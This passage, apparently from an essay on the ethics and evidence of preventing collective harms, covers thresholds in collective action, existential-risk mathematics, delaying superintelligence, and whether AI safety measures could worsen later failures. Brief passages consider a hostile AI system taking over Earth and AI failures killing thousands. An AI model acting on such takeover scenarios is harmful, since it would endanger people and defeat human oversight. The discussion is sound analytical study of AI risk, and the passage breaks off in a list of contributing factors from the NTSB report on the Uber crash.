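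In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase is then less likely to cross a threshold, but crossing one has a larger effect. He also thinks Budolfson looks only at the short term. Farmers may raise the same number of animals this year whatever the price, but lower profits could lead some to leave the business later. Hedden accepts what Budolfson says about Richard, because in that case the buyer knows both the sales history and the threshold. A supermarket shopper knows neither, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds.

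Isaacs and colleagues cite an estimate that a million additional chicken purchases lead to about 760,000 additional chickens. The number is lower than a million because higher demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy less. Since the average is 0.76 chickens per purchase, the purchases cannot all have an effect close to zero. The shopper's purchase could be a rare ineffective one, but she would need a reason to think so. A million purchases spread across the United States in a week would add fewer than three at each supermarket, so it would be strange if hers had almost no effect and the others had a large one.

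They use the same reasoning against the idea that a long supply chain loses the signal from one shopper. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived, the average effect of one purchase would fall by 90%, but so would the average effect of a million purchases. If a million purchases still have a large effect, the chain cannot be losing almost every signal.

This is a convincing answer for chickens, but it relies on data about what large numbers of purchases do.

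### What must someone know about the threshold?

Suppose a disaster happens unless at least K people act, and N other people will act. One more person averts it only if N is exactly K − 1. If H is the harm and c is the cost of acting, her act is worth its cost when

P(N = K − 1) × H > c.

The buyer needs an estimate of how likely K and N are to differ by exactly one, though she doesn't need to know either number. Being unsure about each number doesn't give her that estimate. Hedden notes that Richard might set his production so that the threshold is always well above the sales he expects. A buyer who knew this could be confident that K and N were far apart without knowing either.

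The chance of being pivotal doesn't have to match the average effect either. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an average effect of about 0.01 chickens is enough for Kagan's conclusion.

When there may be many thresholds, as in the chicken market, Isaacs and colleagues show that the argument works under these conditions:

- Many acts together have a substantial effect.
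- Either her act is about as likely to matter as the other acts would be, or she is very uncertain about the total number of acts.
- The way production responds to the total is independent of what the total turns out to be.

They also prove how uncertain the shopper has to be. Let E be the average effect per purchase of N additional purchases, and let t be the probability that total consumption falls within the most likely range of width N. If additional purchases never reduce production, and N of them never add more than bN chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is at least E − bt. In their example, N is a million, E is 0.76, b is 2, and the shopper's estimate of annual consumption has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens. Then t is about 0.04, so one purchase adds at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens on average.

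Voters often know more than shoppers about how likely they are to make a difference. Suppose a million other people vote, and a candidate's expected share of their votes, based on polls, is 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 50,000. If her expected share is 60%, with the same standard deviation, the chance is about 1 in 13 billion. Hedden therefore thinks the expected-value argument can support voting in a close election with high stakes, but not in every election.

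A catastrophe with one threshold can be like either election. Suppose volunteers are building a sandbag wall against a flood that would kill 500 people. The wall needs between 10,001 and 20,000 sandbags, with every number equally likely. If other volunteers will lay about 15,000, one more sandbag has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the flood, so it saves 0.05 lives on average. But if the others will lay only 3,000, one more achieves nothing, even though the threshold is uncertain.

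The volunteers may not be able to tell from past results which situation they are in. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises charity evaluators for predicting the effect of the next donation from the effects of earlier ones. This method works for mosquito nets, because each net protects somebody, but it fails for changes that need many people at once. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Anyone who had judged the campaign against footbinding by its early results would have underestimated the campaign. But many campaigns with poor early results never reach a threshold, so a lack of results is not evidence that a campaign will succeed later.

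### Does every collective harm have a threshold?

Glover's bandits seem to differ from Kagan's shopper, because no single bean turns a satisfied villager into a hungry one. Kagan considers a similar case of Parfit's, in which a thousand people each flip a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause terrible pain.

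Kagan denies that a series of switches could put a victim in pain without any single switch making a difference he can perceive. If we ask the victim after every switch whether he is in pain, he says no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change at some point, and the switch that changes it makes a difference he can perceive.

According to Hedden, Nefsky objects that Kagan simply dismisses the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Hedden instead argues that if each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which is false. So at least one switch makes the pain worse, even if the victim cannot tell which. Similarly, two rooms can differ in temperature by too little for a thermometer to register.

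Hedden does not think, however, that every collective harm has a threshold. Some outcomes may be so hard to compare that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. He argues that on one attractive theory of how to choose in such cases, people should usually do their part. This matters most for harms that build up gradually, such as the weakening of institutions that Vredenburgh describes, where no single decision may clearly make things worse.

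### The desire to make a difference

People may avoid an act with a high expected value because they dislike the thought of achieving nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) contrast wanting to make a difference with wanting the world to be better, which they regard as true benevolence. The two desires can lead to different choices when people are averse to risk.

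Suppose an outbreak will strike one of 100 towns and kill 200 people there, but nobody knows which town. Each of 100 donors can either buy medicine that is certain to save one life elsewhere, or vaccinate one town, with a different town for each donor. Vaccinating a town has a 1% chance of saving 200 people, so it saves two lives on average. But it has a 99% chance of achieving nothing, and donors who are averse enough to that risk will buy the medicine.

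- If all the donors buy medicine, they save 100 lives.
- If all the donors vaccinate, they are certain to save 200 lives, although 99 of them make no difference.

Each donor avoids the risk of making no difference herself, but together they let 100 more people die. Greaves and colleagues call this kind of result collective defeat. Discussing their plans would not help if each donor still cared mainly about her own effect, because her vaccination would have the same 99% chance of achieving nothing. They would have to choose the plan that leaves the fewest people dead.

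Someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make may reject an option with a better range of outcomes. Suppose a dam operator must decide whether to open a gate before she knows which of two equally likely storms will arrive.

| | Storm A | Storm B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | 11 deaths | 1 death |
| Gate open | 0 deaths | 10 deaths |

With the gate closed, there is an even chance of 1 death or 11. With it open, there is an even chance of no deaths or 10, which is plainly better. But opening the gate either prevents 11 deaths or causes 9 more, and an operator who is very averse to making things worse will leave it closed. She might say that it is wrong to cause deaths even to prevent more of them. That reason concerns how she acts, and someone who only wanted as few deaths as possible would open the gate.

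In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Greaves argued that anyone who wants to be confident of making a difference should work on something other than preventing human extinction, because one person's work is very unlikely to determine whether humanity dies out early. Ordinary risk aversion, by contrast, concerns how badly the world might go. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes these attitudes, and describes people averse to the worst outcomes as wanting to prevent them or make them less bad. So two people who both call themselves cautious may disagree about whether to work on preventing a catastrophe.

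### Should we ignore very small probabilities?

Someone who accepts all this may still think some chances are too small to act on. Suppose a stranger asks for £10 and promises to use magic to save a thousand trillion lives. If the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a trillion, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. By that calculation, giving him the money is better than giving it to a hospital that would certainly save one life with it. If people doubted him more, he could offset their doubt by promising to save more lives. Treating probabilities below some cutoff as zero avoids this conclusion.

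A practical argument also supports a cutoff. Nobody can tell whether the chance that the stranger is honest is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion, and the expected value depends on which it is, so an estimate of that value gives little guidance.

The main problem with ignoring small risks is that many of them can add up to a large one. Suppose a company ignores any annual risk below 1 in 10,000. Its reactor has 5,000 valves, and each has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a meltdown this year. The company would never replace a valve, although the total risk is about 22%. It could apply the cutoff to all the valves together, but then it needs a rule for deciding which risks to group. A regulator of many reactors might group the risks differently and reach the opposite decision about the same valve.

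The valve and the stranger also differ in the evidence for their probabilities. Engineers can test thousands of valves, so 1 in 20,000 may be a reliable figure even though it is small. That suggests doubting probabilities with little evidence behind them, rather than every probability below a certain size. Intuition is a poor guide here because people often round small probabilities down to zero, according to psychological research that Isaacs and colleagues cite.

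### Why groups fail when the threshold is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the person deciding cares about everyone affected. But people who must make sacrifices for prevention often care more about their own losses, which changes the effect of uncertainty about a threshold.

Suppose ten households live beside a river that is about to flood. The flood would cost each household €30,000, and a pallet of sandbags costs €1,000. If everyone knows that it takes exactly 100 pallets to stop the flood, each household can buy ten. A household that expects the others to buy their 90 will spend €10,000 to avoid losing €30,000.

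Now suppose the wall is equally likely to need any number of pallets from 51 to 150. Within that range, each extra pallet reduces the chance of a flood by one percentage point. That is worth €3,000 to the ten households together, but only €300 to the household that pays €1,000 for the pallet. If each household considers only its own losses, nobody buys any pallets and each household loses €30,000 in the flood, though splitting the cost of 150 pallets would have kept them all safe for €15,000 each.

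A pallet is worth buying for a selfish household only if the range contains fewer than 30 possible numbers. With 20, each pallet would be worth €1,500 to the household that bought it, as long as that household expected the others to buy enough to bring the total into the range.

Experiments with real money have found a similar pattern. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund held less than €120 at the end, the players risked losing whatever they had kept. The target was known, and the researchers varied the probability of the loss:

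| Chance of losing the remaining money | Groups that reached the target | Average left for a player who gives nothing if the group fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A player who gave €2 every round in a successful group kept €20. Contributing was therefore clearly better than letting the group fail only when the chance of loss was 90%, and even then half the groups missed the target. Players who know the threshold may still not cooperate, because each may hope that somebody else will make up the difference.

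Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied uncertainty about the threshold in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Their groups of ten could discuss targets and make pledges before contributing. When the players knew they needed 150 units, most groups avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about how much money the catastrophe would cost them made little difference. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units, cooperation collapsed. *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) compared narrower and wider ranges. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide, with a sharp change in between.

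*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2015), by Dannenberg and colleagues, supports the main result. Groups always reached a known threshold, but their contributions became more erratic when the threshold was uncertain. They did worst when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, as is usual with an unprecedented catastrophe. Games for modest sums are weak evidence about how governments or companies would behave when lives are at stake.

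The experiments are consistent with Kagan's view. An uncertain threshold can make each contribution worthwhile for the group but not for the contributor. If others hold back as a result, a contribution can lose its value to the group too. For example, if the other nine households buy nothing, a tenth that buys 20 pallets has no chance of making the difference, because the lowest possible threshold is 51. It might achieve more by paying for a survey that narrows the range, or by persuading its neighbours to commit themselves early. In the 2015 experiment, early and credible commitments helped groups cope with the uncertainty.

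## Could a successful intervention leave the world no safer?

Suppose the ten households finish their wall in time and it keeps the river out. The river may rise just as high next year. If the wall holds for only a week, the flood may arrive a week late. Or the households may trust the wall so much that they build more houses behind it, and a later flood that gets over the wall does more damage than the one it stopped.

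### What is one safe century worth?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad studies what happens when the danger returns. He starts with a model he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same period risk, r, which is the probability of catastrophe within that century. The catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

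Let W be the expected value of the future, counting a century only if humanity survives it. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again, which are also worth W. So

W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 0.2, the expected future is four centuries. If r is 0.001, it is 999.

Suppose an intervention removes a fraction f of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v + W, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

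Removing a given fraction of this century's risk adds the same amount to humanity's expected future whatever the value of r. When r is high, there is more danger to remove, but humanity is also likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects balance exactly. If r is 0.2, removing all of this century's risk raises the expected future from four centuries to five. Halving this century's risk adds half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

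A century of life for everybody is worth a great deal. But Thorstad is arguing against the view that reducing the risk of extinction is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty. In this model, an act that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century of life for everybody, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

Cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so it might be fairer to compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. That comparison makes high risk seem even more damaging to Thorstad's opponents' case, because removing one percentage point is worth half a century if r is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%.

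Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v when r is 0.2%, but only 0.5v when r is 20%.

### Cumulative risk and background risk

Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over many centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. When r is 20%, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is about 89%, and removing all of this century's risk lowers it only to about 87%.

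In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that confusing the two kinds of risk makes prevention seem more valuable than it is. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that, if Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

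This works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average extinction risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

People alive today have little control over risks in distant centuries. Later generations would also have to keep the risk low, and nobody today can check on them or punish them if they don't. If one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk and the aim is an average of 1 in a million per generation, about 100,000 other generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

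Even if an intervention succeeds, the dangers it doesn't address may still destroy humanity. The risk from those dangers is called background risk. In Thorstad's model, if a quarter of this century's risk comes from engineered pathogens, making them harmless for the century has a quarter of the value of one century.

Including background risk can change which projects seem worth funding. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. On their highest estimates of the biological danger, the programme would cost between $0.125 and $5 for each year of life it saved.

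Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100. But if the total risk is only 1% per century, the biological programme costs $50 or less and is still the better choice. Emphasising how many dangers humanity faces may therefore weaken the case for removing any one of them.

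### The time of perils

These results change if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later century. The expected future is then 800 centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises it to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries instead of the one gained in the earlier case.

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. How much it raises the value of prevention depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk is afterwards. The table shows how many centuries people gain on average by removing all of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends.

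| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 20.0 | 200.0 |
| 2 centuries | 16.2 | 160.2 |
| 5 centuries | 8.8 | 82.5 |
| 10 centuries | 3.6 | 27.7 |
| 20 centuries | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 50 centuries | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day this weekend but will probably live a long and happy life if she survives it. She should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. If the same daily danger instead lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

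Why would the risk fall? Thorstad considers several possible reasons and finds none of them strong enough.

- **People may become wiser.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting everyone would give such a country at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that.
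- **People may become richer.** In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a rich society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.
- **People may settle other planets.** This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a hostile AI system able to take over Earth would be unable to reach Mars.

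He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. Several of his critics rely on that possibility.

### How likely must lasting safety be?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk because people face it every year that the weapons exist. Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may be a transition risk. If humanity survives the change, the danger may be over. Superintelligence may be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. The reply suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival.

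It also points out that nobody knows the rate of extinction. A well-known review of the economics of climate change assumed 0.1% per year, which leaves less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If a rate of 0.01% is equally likely, the chance rises to about 18%.

If the risk per century is constant, removing all of this century's risk is worth one century whatever the rate is, even though a low rate makes a long future much more plausible. A chance that the risk will fall matters much more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 10% chance that it then drops to 0.1% and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 1 = 20.9 centuries on average. The value is close to one century only if we are nearly certain that no such drop is coming.

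*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar argument with much larger numbers. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity can achieve near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together these make prevention 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed a safe future. But if that future might contain 10⁵² people, dividing its value by 100 hardly matters. Even a doomed civilisation might create enormous value before it ended, for example by running vast numbers of happy digital minds.

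The modest version of this argument is more convincing. With numbers like 10⁵², a defender of prevention can answer any doubt by imagining a larger future, just as the stranger who promised to save lives by magic could by promising more. One commenter on the response notes that in ordinary life, expected payoffs often fall as the promised rewards grow. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". A 10% chance of lasting safety also needs evidence, because the result depends heavily on it. If the chance is 0.1%, removing this century's risk is worth only about 1.2 centuries.

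Another commenter observes that the response adds a premise to the case for prevention. The case now requires that technology is dangerous, that the future could be large, and that some technology, if people use it well, could remove nearly all the other dangers. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has much less reason to accept that last premise.

### When is a delay worth having?

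In Thorstad's model, removing this century's risk delays the danger, because the same danger returns when the century ends. The delay is worth as much as the century that people live through, and more if they use the time to make the later danger smaller.

Suppose humanity will launch a technology that might cause extinction but would end all other existential risks if it worked. Launching it now carries a 20% risk of extinction. Each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk, so the risk would be 18% after one year. Each year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk from other dangers.

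Waiting another year is worthwhile until the launch risk falls just below 5%, which takes 14 years. The total risk, including the risk during the years of waiting, is then about 11%. If nobody does research during those years, the launch stays as dangerous as before and the total risk is about 25%. The other dangers are a reason to hurry only if the technology would end them, because otherwise people would face them whether or not they waited.

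Besides doing research, people can use the time to build defences that work against the later danger, such as vaccine stocks, or to negotiate an agreement that could not have been ready sooner. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. The proposal would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. Without those changes, the delay would be much less useful.

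Delay can also make the later harm worse. If foresters put out every small fire for 30 years, dead wood builds up and the next fire is harder to control. Similarly, if a pause stopped companies from training AI models but let them keep buying faster chips, capability could jump suddenly when it ended.

The value of waiting also depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left would live longer on average if they accepted a 50% chance of living for 1,000 years and a 50% chance of dying at once. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

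In a post introducing the paper, Bostrom says he left out the question of how to time superintelligence to minimise existential risk. Including it could change the answer, because humanity would continue through its descendants if everyone alive today died of old age during a long delay, whereas a failed launch could end it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's support for speed "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

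### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

A climber is four feet above the ground and asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall at some point. Without chalk she will fall soon and break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher first, and the fall may kill her. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it would be wrong to give her the chalk, and that measures to make AI safer may be wrong for the same reason. Their argument has four premises:

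1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Suppose that without a safety measure, an AI system is certain to fail soon and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, the system becomes more powerful and would kill a million people if it failed. If failure is still certain, 990,000 more people die with the measure than without it. But if the measure reduces the chance of failure to below 1%, the expected number of deaths is lower with it. In general, a measure that makes a failure 100 times worse has to make it more than 100 times less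 likely to reduce expected deaths.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can be so reliable, because the people who write the rules and the code make mistakes. Preventing every disaster requires a precision that causing one does not. Even if AI also improved our defences, a catastrophe could happen during a brief period when the danger exceeded them.

These are good reasons to think that safety is difficult, but they don't make failure certain. As with extinction, it matters whether the danger declines. A small constant risk will eventually lead to failure if the system runs for long enough. But if the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total risk can never exceed 2%.

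The second premise is plausible for a system that keeps gaining power without limit. If AI stopped improving, as it does in some of the survival scenarios that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss, later failures might be no worse than earlier ones. Some measures also reduce the damage from a failure. For example, a climber with handles fixed to the rock will climb higher, but she can also grab one as she falls. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles could be a great idea, but reply that damage from a powerful AI system would be much harder to undo than to cause, and that deaths could not be undone at all.

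The first failure may also be a poor guide to the total harm. They imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be the much larger one on the town, but 2,000 fewer people will die overall. They agree that you should save the village, but suggest that its destruction might lead the town to protect itself. With these figures, letting the village be destroyed would save more lives only if it reduced the town's chance of destruction by more than about 7 percentage points. A small AI disaster might similarly prompt precautions against a larger one, but Vredenburgh's doubts about whether an accident would lead to a ban apply here too.

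The third premise is false for many safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues say that their argument does not apply to locking a door or sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't make burglars or instruments more dangerous. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper objects that it overlooks pausing or stopping development, the main measure that people such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky propose. That would be like persuading the climber to come down. The paper does mention restrictions on hardware and a ban on some AI research as policies that its argument might support.

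The fourth premise requires counting benefits as well as harms. Checklists may have helped airlines operate larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but Cappelen and colleagues accept that the benefits of air travel outweigh this harm. They think the long-term benefits of AI are too uncertain to rely on in the same way, though a critic could reply that the long-term harms are uncertain too.

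The argument is strongest against measures that make AI easier to sell or quicker to deploy. If AI seems safe, it may attract more investment and develop faster. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a related conclusion about developers that care mainly about their own survival. They should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

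Suppose such a developer will launch a system as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to 5%, which it expects to happen in two years. A new technique then halves the risk at every date, and the risk will now reach 5% in one year. If the developer launches then, the launch is as dangerous as before and happens a year earlier. If it kept to the original date, the risk would be 2.5%. The technique would make the world safer only if somebody stopped the developer from bringing the launch forward.

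## Can anyone tell whether a prevention worked?

Suppose the developer keeps to its original date, uses the new technique, and launches its system without a catastrophe. That outcome would be only weak evidence that the technique works, because a safe launch was likely either way, with a probability of 97.5% if the technique halved the risk and 95% if it did nothing.

The ratio of the first probability to the second, about 1.03, measures how strongly the safe launch supports the technique. Someone who at first thought the technique was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should now put the probability that it works at 50.6%.

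### How long must nothing happen?

A longer quiet record is stronger evidence, but for rare events its strength grows very slowly. Imagine a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. A government adopts a measure that either halves this risk or does nothing. We can calculate how many quiet years would favour "it worked" over "it did nothing" by ten to one:

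1. If the measure did nothing, the probability of n quiet years in a row is 0.99ⁿ.
2. If it halved the risk, the probability is 0.995ⁿ.
3. The quiet record therefore favours the measure by a ratio of (0.995/0.99)ⁿ.
4. Setting this ratio to 10 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 10 / ln(0.995/0.99) = 2.3026/0.005038, or about 457 years.

If there is an even chance that the measure worked, evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten would raise that chance to 91%, but ten years without a catastrophe would raise it only to 51%. Even if the measure removed the risk completely, evidence with a ratio of ten would take a long time to gather.

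| Yearly risk without the measure | Quiet years needed if it halves the risk | Quiet years needed if it removes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 22 |
| 1% | 457 | 229 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 2,301 |

The government would probably never see 457 years in a row without a catastrophe. Even if the measure halves the 1% annual risk, the chance of that is only about 10%. A single catastrophe would also cancel the evidence from about 138 quiet years, because a catastrophe is twice as likely in any given year if the measure does nothing.

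The calculation assumes that everybody agrees the risk was 1% to begin with. Suppose some people think the danger was never real, and that the yearly risk was always 0.01%. The probability of a quiet century is then:

- 37% if the risk was 1% and the measure did nothing
- 61% if the risk was 1% and the measure halved it
- 99% if the risk was always 0.01%.

If the three possibilities were equally likely at the start, their probabilities after a quiet century are 19%, 31% and 50%. The chance that the measure worked has fallen from 33% to 31%, because a quiet century is better evidence that there was little danger than that the measure worked. A government that prevents a disaster may therefore find it harder to persuade people that the disaster was ever likely.

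Human extinction raises a further problem because it would leave nobody to observe it. Anyone who looks at the past will therefore find that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence from our survival so far.

Records build up faster when many similar things face the same danger. If a country has 1,000 dams that fail independently, and a measure cuts the yearly risk for each from 1% to 0.5%, engineers should see about five failures a year instead of ten. A few years of records would probably reveal the difference, but records of global catastrophes can't build up this way because there is only one world.

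### What a perfect trial leaves open

In a hypothetical trial, engineers randomly choose which chemical plants receive a safety measure. Serious leaks occur at 30% of the plants without the measure and 20% of the plants with it. With enough plants, the engineers can be confident that the measure reduces leaks, but they can't tell at which plants it prevented one.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to estimate three probabilities that Judea Pearl defined for questions of this kind. Let x mean that a plant has the measure and y that it does not leak, with x′ and y′ for the opposites. A subscript marks what would happen if somebody added or withheld the measure, so y_x means that the plant would not leak with the measure.

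- **The probability of necessity** is P(y′_x′ | x, y). A plant has the measure and did not leak. How likely is it that it would have leaked without the measure?
- **The probability of sufficiency** is P(y_x | x′, y′). A plant lacked the measure and leaked. How likely is it that the measure would have saved it?
- **The probability of necessity and sufficiency** is P(y_x, y′_x′). How likely is it that a plant would leak without the measure but not with it?

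As with the earlier example of quiet decades, the data give only upper and lower limits for these probabilities. Two very different groups of 100 plants would produce the same results:

| How the plant would respond | The measure never causes a leak | The measure causes as many leaks as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks only without the measure | 10 | 30 |
| Leaks only with the measure | 0 | 20 |
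| Leaks either way | 20 | 0 |
| Never leaks | 70 | 50 |

In both columns, 30 plants would leak without the measure and 20 with it. The measure therefore prevents a leak in between 10% and 30% of plants and causes one in between 0% and 20%. Tian and Pearl prove that data of this kind cannot narrow these limits without further assumptions. Their formula for the probability of necessity and sufficiency is

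max[0, P(y_x) − P(y_x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y_x), P(y′_x′)].

Here the lower limit is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the upper limit is the smaller of 0.80 and 0.30.

If a plant has the measure and did not leak, the probability that the measure prevented a leak is between 10/80 and 30/80, or 12.5% to 37.5%. If a plant lacked the measure and leaked, the probability that the measure would have prevented the leak is between 1/3 and 1. The lower figure in each range is correct if the measure can never cause a leak. Engineers would have to check this, because a new safety valve, for example, might stick.

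Lawyers face the same problem. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if the exposure more than doubled its risk. If no other factor explains the increase, more than doubling the risk does mean that the harm probably would not have happened without the exposure. But a smaller increase does not prove that the harm would probably have happened anyway. Leaks were only 1.5 times as common in plants without the measure, yet the measure might have prevented every leak in those plants.

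Records of what people choose outside a trial can change the answer. The trial showed that 30% of all plants would leak without the measure. Suppose that outside the trial, half of all plants adopt it, and 30% of those leak, compared with 10% of the rest. For the overall rate without the measure to be 30%, adopters would have had to leak 50% of the time without it. The measure therefore lowered their leak rate from 50% to 30%, even though they still leaked more often than the other plants. For an adopting plant that did not leak, the probability that the measure prevented a leak is between 29% and 71%.

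Knowing part of how a measure works can narrow the limits further, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains. Exact answers require stronger assumptions. According to *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024), these may not hold in practice.

### When there are many disasters but no trial

Researchers cannot assign hurricanes at random, but storms and floods are common enough that they can compare places that prepared with places that did not. Healy and Malhotra made this comparison for American counties in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They treated the three years before each presidential election as one cycle, and estimated that a 1% increase over two cycles in federal spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.

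Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over the previous two cycles, so a 1% increase was $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. After allowing for later years, interest and defences that wear out, they estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage in total.

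The margin of error in Healy and Malhotra's estimate implies that a dollar prevented between about $1.60 and $13 of damage in one cycle. The government spent more in places that had recently had disasters, and damage usually falls after an unusually bad period whether or not anybody prepares. When they took earlier damage and relief spending into account, the estimated effect of a 1% increase fell from 0.134% to 0.106%. They also caution that the next dollar may prevent less than the average dollar did, because governments probably choose the most urgent projects first.

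### Would the car's own brakes have saved her?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause is that the human operator was looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. The investigators also listed contributing factors:

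- Uber did not assess risks adequately, supervise its operators effectively, or do enough to stop them from becoming complacent. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture.
- The pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

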